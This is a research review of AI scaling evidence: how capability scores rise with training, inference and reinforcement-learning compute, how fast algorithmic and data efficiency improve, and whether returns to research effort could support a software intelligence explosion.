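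Even the central slope has a standard error of 0.19, so a 95% interval for the increase in compute needed to go from 50% to 80% runs from about 15-fold to more than 2,000-fold. Throughout that range, each equal step in log-odds still multiplies the compute needed by the same factor.

The finding that drew most attention is that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half remains unexplained after accounting for compute, date and developer. Compute explains more at the frontier because it grew so much there. Between Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and GPT-4.5, which scored 85%, training compute rose about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. At 0.79 log-odds per order of magnitude, that increase contributes 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and company differences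 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did 1.3 worse, relative to Llama 2 70B, than its compute, date and developer would suggest.

That conclusion depends on using one slope for models of every size. With the slope of 0.47 that Mertens and colleagues found for the larger models, the increase of 3.7 orders of magnitude in compute would contribute 1.7, or about two-thirds of the gain. The conclusion also depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the contribution at the original slope would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best of the later models, at 73%. Compute then contributed 1.5, compared with a total rise of 1.8. Compute remains the largest factor under each of these changes, though its share varies.

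Scale can account for a large share of capability gains even if compute is an inefficient way to improve a model, because companies bought an enormous amount of it. Compute efficiency also varies widely between models. Among the major developers' models, after adjusting for date and developer, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from each unit of compute as one at the 10th percentile would get from 41 units. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap was 186-fold. A single firm can therefore train two models in the same period whose efficiency differs by a factor of 40 or more.

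Some of that gap probably reflects real skill or luck in training, some reflects specialisation, and some is likely due to bad data. Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard, where many models are modified versions of other models. Mertens and colleagues found data sizes for 211 base models, which lie behind 770 of the leaderboard's entries. They used the base model's figure for any modified version whose developer had not reported a separate one. Two versions with the same recorded compute can therefore get very different scores because of later training that is mostly missing from the compute figure.

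### What the fits leave out

All of these estimates depend on how much compute went into each model, which the leading companies mostly don't disclose. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH Level 5 the gain was about 17 points, though the trend was much noisier. But Denain had to leave out many of the best models, including o1, for lack of compute estimates. Ho and colleagues' estimate of k relies on Llama families from 2023 and 2024. Nobody outside the labs can check whether the same slope holds for the frontier models of 2026.

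Distillation makes even a published compute figure misleading. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, so some of the small model's ability comes from compute counted only for the larger model. This makes small models look too good for their compute and flattens the line of capability against compute within a model family. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them let the researchers add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with a k of 0.15. They also point out that nobody can be sure which models to exclude, since o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, the benefit of a good teacher model counts as "secret sauce".

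The biggest omission is progress since o1 appeared in September 2024. Companies now also improve models through reinforcement learning and by having them generate more reasoning before they answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten such reasoning models because their data did not cover the compute used for that reasoning. With those models included, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

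### The cost of longer thinking

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a chart that OpenAI published with o1 to estimate how much extra inference compute, or thinking time, a model needs to score higher. Giving o1 100 times more inference compute raised its score on the AIME maths exam from about 20% to about 80%, a gain of about 1.4 in log-odds for every tenfold increase. Ord found a similar climb for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. Other combinations of model and test levelled off below 80% or climbed more slowly.

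More computation at inference can partly replace training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by about a factor of 10. In MIRI's own example, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. Training happens once, but the model must generate the extra tokens every time someone uses it, so the trade suits a model that people will use rarely.

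McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested how far such gains go in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), running up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. On the five non-cybersecurity benchmarks, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual limits. Models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit answers repeatedly. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual limits on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks), while other benchmarks gained less.

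Newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. Comparing models at only one small budget can therefore miss part of the improvement between generations and make the compute that went into a newer model look less productive than it was. Some of the gains came from telling models whether each answer was right, which a user with an unsolved problem usually can't do.

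In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied much longer efforts. They gave four AI agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a piece of software run faster. These problems have no perfect answer, so an agent can keep improving its solution. The researchers rated the best solution at each token budget on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

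The agents were compared with the simple strategy of starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. Suppose one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins at odds of ten to one. Those odds correspond to a 400-point difference in Elo, so starting afresh gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem.

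Several agents beat this rate at small budgets because they learned from their earlier attempts. Their gains slowed as the budget grew, and when Liu and colleagues pooled the problems, all four agents were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase by the largest budgets. More tokens still helped, but an agent gained less by continuing than it would have by starting again. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three separate sessions scored 264 points higher than using them in one long session and 355 points higher than splitting them among ten short ones. The best human contestants in programming competitions kept improving for days without slowing in this way, and overtook the agents. These figures don't measure how much better the solutions became, because Elo ratings depend only on which solution is better.

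High spending on tokens can reflect longer tasks rather than diminishing returns. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that a task twice as long takes about twice the work, for both models and people. Returns diminish only once a model reaches the limit of its ability and needs disproportionately more tokens to go further. If a model's time horizon and its cost per task both double, its cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same.

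### The cost of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how the results depend on compute. They fitted this curve to the share of problems a model solves:

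*gain so far = possible gain × 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)*

The formula simplifies to f/(1 − f) = (C/C_mid)^B, where f is the fraction of the possible gain achieved so far, C is the RL compute, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When B is 1, going from 50% to 80% of the possible gain requires multiplying the total RL compute by four, and going from 80% to 95% requires multiplying it by almost five.

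This is a much smaller increase in compute than the 57 and 94 times for pretraining, but it yields only a share of a limited gain. For a fixed model and fixed training problems, the score has a ceiling that no amount of RL compute can raise. The best recipe that Khatri and colleagues found had a ceiling of 61% on their maths problems. Near that ceiling, the compute needed for each further point grows without limit, whereas the formula with k has no ceiling. Changes of method can raise the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

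The curve predicts well under good conditions. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the results from the second half followed it closely. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar curves and found that their reliability varied with the training problems and the subject tested.

The best-known estimate for frontier models is again Ord's. On OpenAI's chart, o1's AIME score rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute, half the gain from the same multiple of inference compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this, as its score rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL compute.

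Ord assumed that each hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between the early GPT generations improved capability about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute would. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching one of those increases would take about a million times more RL compute.

That number depends on several rough conversions. If one order of magnitude of training compute is worth one to two of inference compute, as Villalobos and Atkinson estimated, the same reasoning gives between 10,000 and 100 million. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 chart, that Ord read the slopes from a handful of points, and that the slope depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, their own training method had more than twice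 the slope of a common alternative, though they used far less compute than o1 did. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude, so a 10,000-fold increase would become a 100-fold increase. Epoch's objection seems right to me, because the 10,000-fold figure describes OpenAI's methods of 2024 and early 2025, and labs have had strong reasons to improve on them.

Ord's argument about total cost depends less on the exact slope. RL was a tiny part of training at first. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. A chart from the company xAI suggested that RL already cost as much as pretraining for its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord concluded that RL might bring one more jump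 beyond GPT-5, after which its cheap gains would end. By June 2026 the highest ECI score had risen from GPT-5's 150 to Claude Fable 5's 162.5, but the labs haven't published how much of that gain came from RL, so it doesn't show whether Ord's prediction was right.

The compute that pretraining or RL needs for a given gain also depends on how much of the other a model gets. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models small enough to let them try 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly fixed amount to the share of puzzles solved, and this amount was larger for models with more pretraining. As total compute grew, the best split shifted towards RL, whose share rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with a billion parameters, trained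 on mathematical text, also gained more from RL after longer pretraining. These models are much smaller than frontier models, but if the pattern holds for larger ones, a lab that increases pretraining and RL together will need less compute for a given gain than a slope measured for either one alone would suggest.

Gains from RL may also be narrower than gains from pretraining. Cheng and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A curve fitted to maths scores can therefore understate how much compute RL needs to improve general capability, because a lab may have to train a model on each new field separately.

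## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Labs are spending more on training and also learning to get the same capability from less compute. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. By comparing gpt-oss-20b with older GPT models, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell two- to fivefold a year.

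In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, capability = k × ln(compute) + b, better methods and data raise b. If b rises while k stays the same, a lab can reach its old capability with a smaller value of k × ln(compute). The logarithm of compute falls by the rise in b divided by k, so compute itself falls by this factor:

*yearly saving = exp(yearly rise in b / k)*

Among frontier models that did not learn from a larger model's answers, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP this year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. A lab that kept its training compute constant would still gain about 0.3 units a year, or 7 ECI points.

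This progress cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability, so the whole curve of compute against capability moves down without becoming flatter. After a year of such progress, reaching any given capability takes a sixth of the compute it used to, but gaining ten more ECI points still multiplies the compute by 12.

### Why the estimates run from 1 to 50

Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which affects the answer in two ways. It is the divisor in the formula, and it also determines how much of the past improvement to credit to compute. Of the 0.55 units that frontier capability gained each year, fivefold growth in compute explains k × ln(5), and b must explain the rest:

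*yearly saving = exp((0.55 − k × ln 5) / k) = exp(0.55/k) / 5*

Yearly growth in effective compute is exp(0.55/k), which is 16-fold with Llama 2's k and 98-fold with Llama 3.1's. Dividing by 5 gives savings of about 3-fold and 20-fold. With a lower k, better methods account for more of the past gain, and each unit of b corresponds to more compute.

Ho and colleagues did not subtract in this way. They calculated b for each model and measured how fast it rose, which gave similar results:

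| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Yearly saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 5 times (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 4 times (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 20 times (7–50) |

The range of 1 to 50 runs from the bottom of the Llama 2 interval to the top of the Llama 3.1 interval. It may be too narrow, because the intervals include the uncertainty in how fast b rose but not the uncertainty in each family's k, which is estimated from four models.

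Other ways of fitting the same data mostly amount to choosing a different k. A single line through all models gives an inflated k of 0.22, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. A regression on both compute and release date gives a factor of 20 a year, which implies a k of about 0.12. But compute and release date rose together, so their effects are hard to separate in this regression.

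Ho and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use k. They tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of several narrow bands of capability. The median saving was about tenfold a year, but estimates for individual bands ranged from twofold to 400-fold because a few models can greatly change the slope of the trend line. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a saving of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, a year.

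### Older models, prices and time horizons

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study led by Ho, is the source of the often-quoted estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Using 231 models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months. It covers only pretraining and ends before the first reasoning models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also assumes that all labs had equally good methods at any given date, which Ho has since called "clearly false". The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its range of two to six times a year from a 2024 study.

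Prices give a more recent estimate of a slightly different quantity. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It focuses on models with freely available weights, because anyone can offer them and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year, or 3.2-fold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8 for the latter figure.

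That result comes from 35 prices, all for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With all 72 prices for open models, the adjusted trend was a factor of 0.85 a year, so the compute needed seems to have risen slightly, though the interval allows for a modest fall. The narrower sample is the better guide to what the best methods can do, but the estimate depends heavily on which models are included.

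The cost of running a model can also fall without the cost of training one falling. A developer can train a small model on far more data than usual, which takes extra training compute but makes every later answer cheaper. The near agreement between the two estimates therefore means little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists them alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All three figures imply halving times of between six and eight months, but one of the estimates is for pretraining compute and the other is for the price of answers.

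Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts such rates in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. The price-based 3.2-fold fall is 1.17 log points a year. Log points are convenient because they add up where factors multiply, which makes it possible to split a trend into shares. Tadepalli splits the growth in time horizons this way, using a rate of algorithmic progress from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 2025 forecast of time horizons. Their rate is 1.27 log points a year (3.6-fold), while training compute grew by 1.50 (4.5-fold):

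*software share = 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) = 46%*

METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If software accounts for 46% of that growth and continues at the same pace, horizons would double about every 285 days with training compute held fixed. The interval around the rate of 1.27 implies that software's share is between 31% and 71%, so the doubling time could be from six to fourteen months.

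Nobody has observed horizons growing while compute stayed constant, so the accuracy of the 46% figure depends on the rate used to calculate it. Tadepalli gets 40% using the rate from the 2024 study and 52% using the capability scores of Ho and colleagues. All three calculations also assume that software would have improved just as fast if labs had not been buying more compute.

### Methods that save more at larger scale

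The high estimates are hard to reconcile with how little AI models have visibly changed. If software had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho makes this comparison for Epoch AI but still guesses that progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This guess is higher than most of the measurements because it includes improvements to later stages of training. The first reasoning models alone brought gains on GPQA and MATH equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute.

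In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where the gains came from. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and swapped out one improvement at a time to measure how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Going from an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to a modern transformer reduced it 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold.

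But the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | Yes |
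| Hoffmann's balance of model size and data instead of Kaplan's | 3.7 times | Yes |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times | No |

Together, these changes cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,400, and the first two account for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total reduction might be only about 20-fold.

The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the table extrapolates their trends by about five orders of magnitude. The first two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the difference between the two slopes was made 25% larger or smaller, but that test can't establish whether the trends stay straight over such a distance. The 2024 study looked for changes in slope in the historical record and concluded that their effect was negligible. However, that record contains few cases of one method used at very different scales, so such changes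 would be hard to detect. The experiments are good evidence that slopes can differ, though they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in today's largest runs.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, while published estimates of the transformer's savings at large scale range from a factor of 10 to 50.

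A single method can look like a steady stream of inventions if its savings grow with compute. Suppose a lab adopts a new design whose saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and the lab increases its compute tenfold every year. Compared with the old design, the new one needs half as much compute in the first year, a quarter as much in the second and an eighth as much in the third. An outsider would measure a twofold improvement in algorithms each year, even though the lab has invented nothing since the first year.

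The measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers.

This makes a single summary figure hard to defend. Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four rates and gets 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold. The price-based estimate gets half the weight, and the rest is split equally among the 2024 study, a study of image recognition, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that doesn't depend on scale. That last rate is only 0.09 log points, or 9%, a year. The average therefore combines rates that include the benefit of growing scale with one that excludes it.

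### Better data

Better training data also lowers the compute needed for a given capability, but most estimates credit that saving to algorithms. In *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the apparent progress in algorithms. Early models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now filter their data heavily, choose the mix carefully and generate artificial text for the tasks they want a model to do. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data.

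Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much compute better data and better training recipes each save. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

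Changing the data and the recipe together cut the compute needed about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold a year. Multiplying their separate savings would give 44-fold, so the gains from better data and better recipes seem to partly overlap. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found nearly the same rate, about 1.6-fold a year, from algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed, so the low total doesn't show how much data contributes.

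Patel and Han don't conclude that work on models mattered little. Much of that work made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, which a test on small models can't detect. Small models also benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste. A frontier model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower quality. The 12-fold figure could therefore be too high for frontier models, and the 3.7-fold figure too low.

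Ho thinks better data and methods that save more compute at larger scale both matter, but doubts that either explains everything. Some studies tried to leave out models trained on artificial data or on another model's answers and still found fast progress. On the other hand, models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain but scale-dependent methods can't.

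### What a lab could gain with fixed hardware

These explanations lead to different predictions for a lab whose training compute stops growing. If progress comes from many improvements that work equally well at any scale, researchers can keep finding them, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 7 ECI points a year would still apply. If it comes from methods that save more at larger scales, part of the progress stops when compute stops growing. The lab whose saving was doubling would keep its 8-fold advantage but never reach 16-fold. The estimate that time horizons would double in 285 days would also be too short, because some of the 46% credited to software came from growing compute.

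Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this as a formula, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

*capability = min(A, T) × T*

With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab has more compute. If AI progress worked this way, AI researchers could greatly improve algorithms and still have to wait for more chips.

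Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less restrictive reading of the evidence, in which labs may have developed methods that favour large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. With fixed compute, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds of improvement. Ho suspects that large gains of that kind are hard to find, since labs would otherwise have found them already. That argument is only a partial answer, because a lab that expects five times as much compute next year has less need to search for them.

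Hardware can also be fixed at a very large scale. A lab that stays at 10²⁶ FLOP would get the full benefit of a new design that becomes useful at that scale. Such a design is hard to recognise because it may look useless in a small trial. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought, argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and points out that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of top-end chips. That explains why labs with little compute fall behind, but a leading lab would still have those chips if its total stopped growing.

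Progress through better data depends less on ever larger training runs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements in data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. If so, AI could speed up this work considerably without more hardware. However, most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl, and the gains from choosing more carefully from a fixed supply are limited.

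### Reaching an old capability and reaching a new one

Many of the fastest estimates describe catching up, in which a developer reaches a capability that an earlier model already had. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute that any model had used to reach each level of a capability index. A weighted average across the levels gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, so the compute needed halves every two months. The weights are subjective and strongly affect the result. According to Epoch AI, the median estimate was 16-fold, the author's own overall guess was 20-fold, and one level gave 30,000-fold.

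Some of this speed may come from developers training for the benchmarks. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, is a bigger problem for applying the rate to the frontier. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT had to learn from.

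Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute to train a model that scores 150 on the ECI, and a second lab uses 3 units to distil it into a model with the same score. The compute needed to score 150 has fallen 33-fold. An ordinary improvement in methods of that size would also let the second lab score nearly 164 with 100 units, since each tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points. Distillation doesn't allow this because there is no model at 164 to learn from, so the compute needed to reach 164 for the first time is almost unchanged.

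The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a frontier lab can use an existing model to write or select training data for the next one. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate is still a better guide to the frontier than MIRI's 60-fold, because it leaves out known distilled models and follows models that set new records. Their estimate rose to ninefold when they instead followed the models with the highest b, which were the most capable for their compute but not always the most capable overall.

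Catching up can also be slower than progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the whole field shared a 7.5-fold efficiency gain over the period they studied, but a leading company may have other methods that it keeps secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that such secrets could slow followers substantially. Methods that help mainly at large scale can also slow followers, since a developer with little compute gains little from them even after they become public.

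In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score generally fell five- to tenfold a year. But over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the top-scoring models were larger and reasoned for longer before answering.

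## How much research effort each gain in efficiency takes

Labs employ more researchers every year to find better methods and data. If efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year with a constant research staff, each improvement would be as easy to find as the last. But if the same rise takes twice as many researchers every year, improvements are getting harder to find, and the pace holds only because labs keep hiring.

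Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. For AI software it reads:

*dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)*

*A* is software efficiency, which doubles whenever the training compute needed for a given capability halves. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time it takes to train a model to GPT-2's level of prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* rose 700-fold by that measure. The left-hand side, *dA/dt*, is the speed at which *A* is rising. *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that converts effort into progress.

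The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them will try the same ideas or wait for each other's results, so λ is probably lower. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

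The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which turns the speed into a percentage growth rate:

*growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β*

If β is 0, the same staff can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, their yearly percentage gain halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled. One reason to expect β to be above 0 in AI is that labs can make some of the easiest gains only once. Tadepalli's examples are deleting duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

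Suppose a lab wants to keep the same percentage growth after *A* has doubled. *A*^β is now 2^β times as large, so *R*^λ must also grow by a factor of 2^β, and *R* itself by 2^(β/λ). The returns to research effort, *r*, are the inverse of that last exponent:

*r = λ/β*

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the effort needed for the next one by 2^(1/*r*), which is 4 if *r* is 0.5, 2 if *r* is 1 and about 1.4 if *r* is 2. Equivalently, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) doubles once. If annual effort grows by a constant factor, cumulative effort eventually grows by the same factor each year, so it makes little difference which one researchers measure.

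The main question about *r* is whether it is above 1. If AI systems did all the research, doubling their efficiency would let a lab run twice as many of them on the same chips. The next doubling would come faster if *r* were above 1, because it would need less than twice the effort, and slower if *r* were below 1, because it would need more. An *r* above 1 is therefore the usual condition for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more computing hardware or human staff.

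### Reading r off two growth rates

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio follows from two quantities that people can at least try to measure. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives:

*ln(growth rate of A) = ln δ + λ × ln R − β × ln A*

On a steady path the growth rate of *A* stays the same from year to year, so the changes in the last two terms must cancel. That means λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*, and so:

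*r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R*

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year (2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86 (2.4-fold), which makes *r* 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. To keep efficiency growing at this rate by hiring alone, a lab would have to go from 1,000 researchers to about 74,000 in five years.

How quickly progress would slow if hiring stopped depends on λ as well as on the ratio *r*. Suppose staff numbers froze and AI gave no help. If λ is 1, the equation implies that efficiency growth would fall from 2.5-fold a year to 1.6-fold after one year and 1.2-fold after five. If λ is 0.6, it would fall to 1.8-fold after one year and 1.3-fold after five. The slowdown is milder in the second case because, for a given *r*, a lower λ means a lower β, with part of the apparent rise in the difficulty of finding ideas explained by researchers being less productive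 when more of them work at once.

Dividing the two rates is valid only if both have been steady for some time, and they haven't been. Tadepalli's staff figure covers the hiring boom since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while three of the four estimates behind the disputed efficiency figure go back to about 2012. If growth in effort has recently sped up and efficiency growth hasn't yet caught up, the ratio will understate *r*.

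The bigger problem is deciding what counts as research effort. Tadepalli's 0.86 lies between a figure for OpenAI's staff (0.85) and one for headcount across the leading AI labs (0.88). But Cunningham and colleagues warn that employees are not the same as researchers. If sales and support staff have grown fastest, research effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and *r* is higher. Labs also do research with compute. Tadepalli reports two broader measures of effort, and either one would change the answer a great deal:

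| What counts as research effort | Growth (log points a year) | *r* if efficiency grows by 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading labs | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Lab staff plus compute for experiments | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |

The middle row weights each input by its share of research spending, giving compute about two-thirds of the weight. This makes sense if labs divide their budgets well, so that an extra dollar buys about as much progress whether they spend it on people or chips. As a shortcut, Cunningham and colleagues suggest subtracting the growth in the price of research inputs from the growth in total research spending. They know of no suitable price index, though, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't.

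None of these rows is a perfect measure. The first omits an input that labs spend more on than staff, and the last includes many people whose work never reaches a frontier model. Predicting what a large number of AI systems doing research would achieve without extra chips also requires knowing how far labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers to that question from two models of the same four labs.

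### Harder ideas in other fields

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 study of several industries by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the study found that maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken substantially more research labour over time. For the United States economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put *r* at about 0.32. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* repeats the calculation and gets 0.25. Each doubling of productivity multiplies the research effort needed by about 9 if *r* is 0.32, and by 16 if it is 0.25.

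*r* can be above 1 even where ideas are getting harder to find. Computer hardware is one of Bloom's examples, yet Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of computing power has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For AI chips between 2006 and 2022, the figure was about five. Both figures may be somewhat too high. But an *r* of 5 would mean that ideas were getting harder to find only slowly, with each halving taking 15% more effort than the one before.

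The economy's 0.32 and the chips' 5 are less comparable than they seem, because a doubling is a different achievement in each field. Doubling what an economy produces from the same inputs takes generations, while the cost of computing has halved every few years. Like diminishing returns to compute, *r* depends on the scale used to measure *A*. Replacing *A* with its square would double *r* without any change in the research. Forethought counts AI software as doubled when it adds as much to AI's total thinking as running twice as many copies would. This is the right unit for asking whether AI can sustain its own progress, but most of the available data measure something else.

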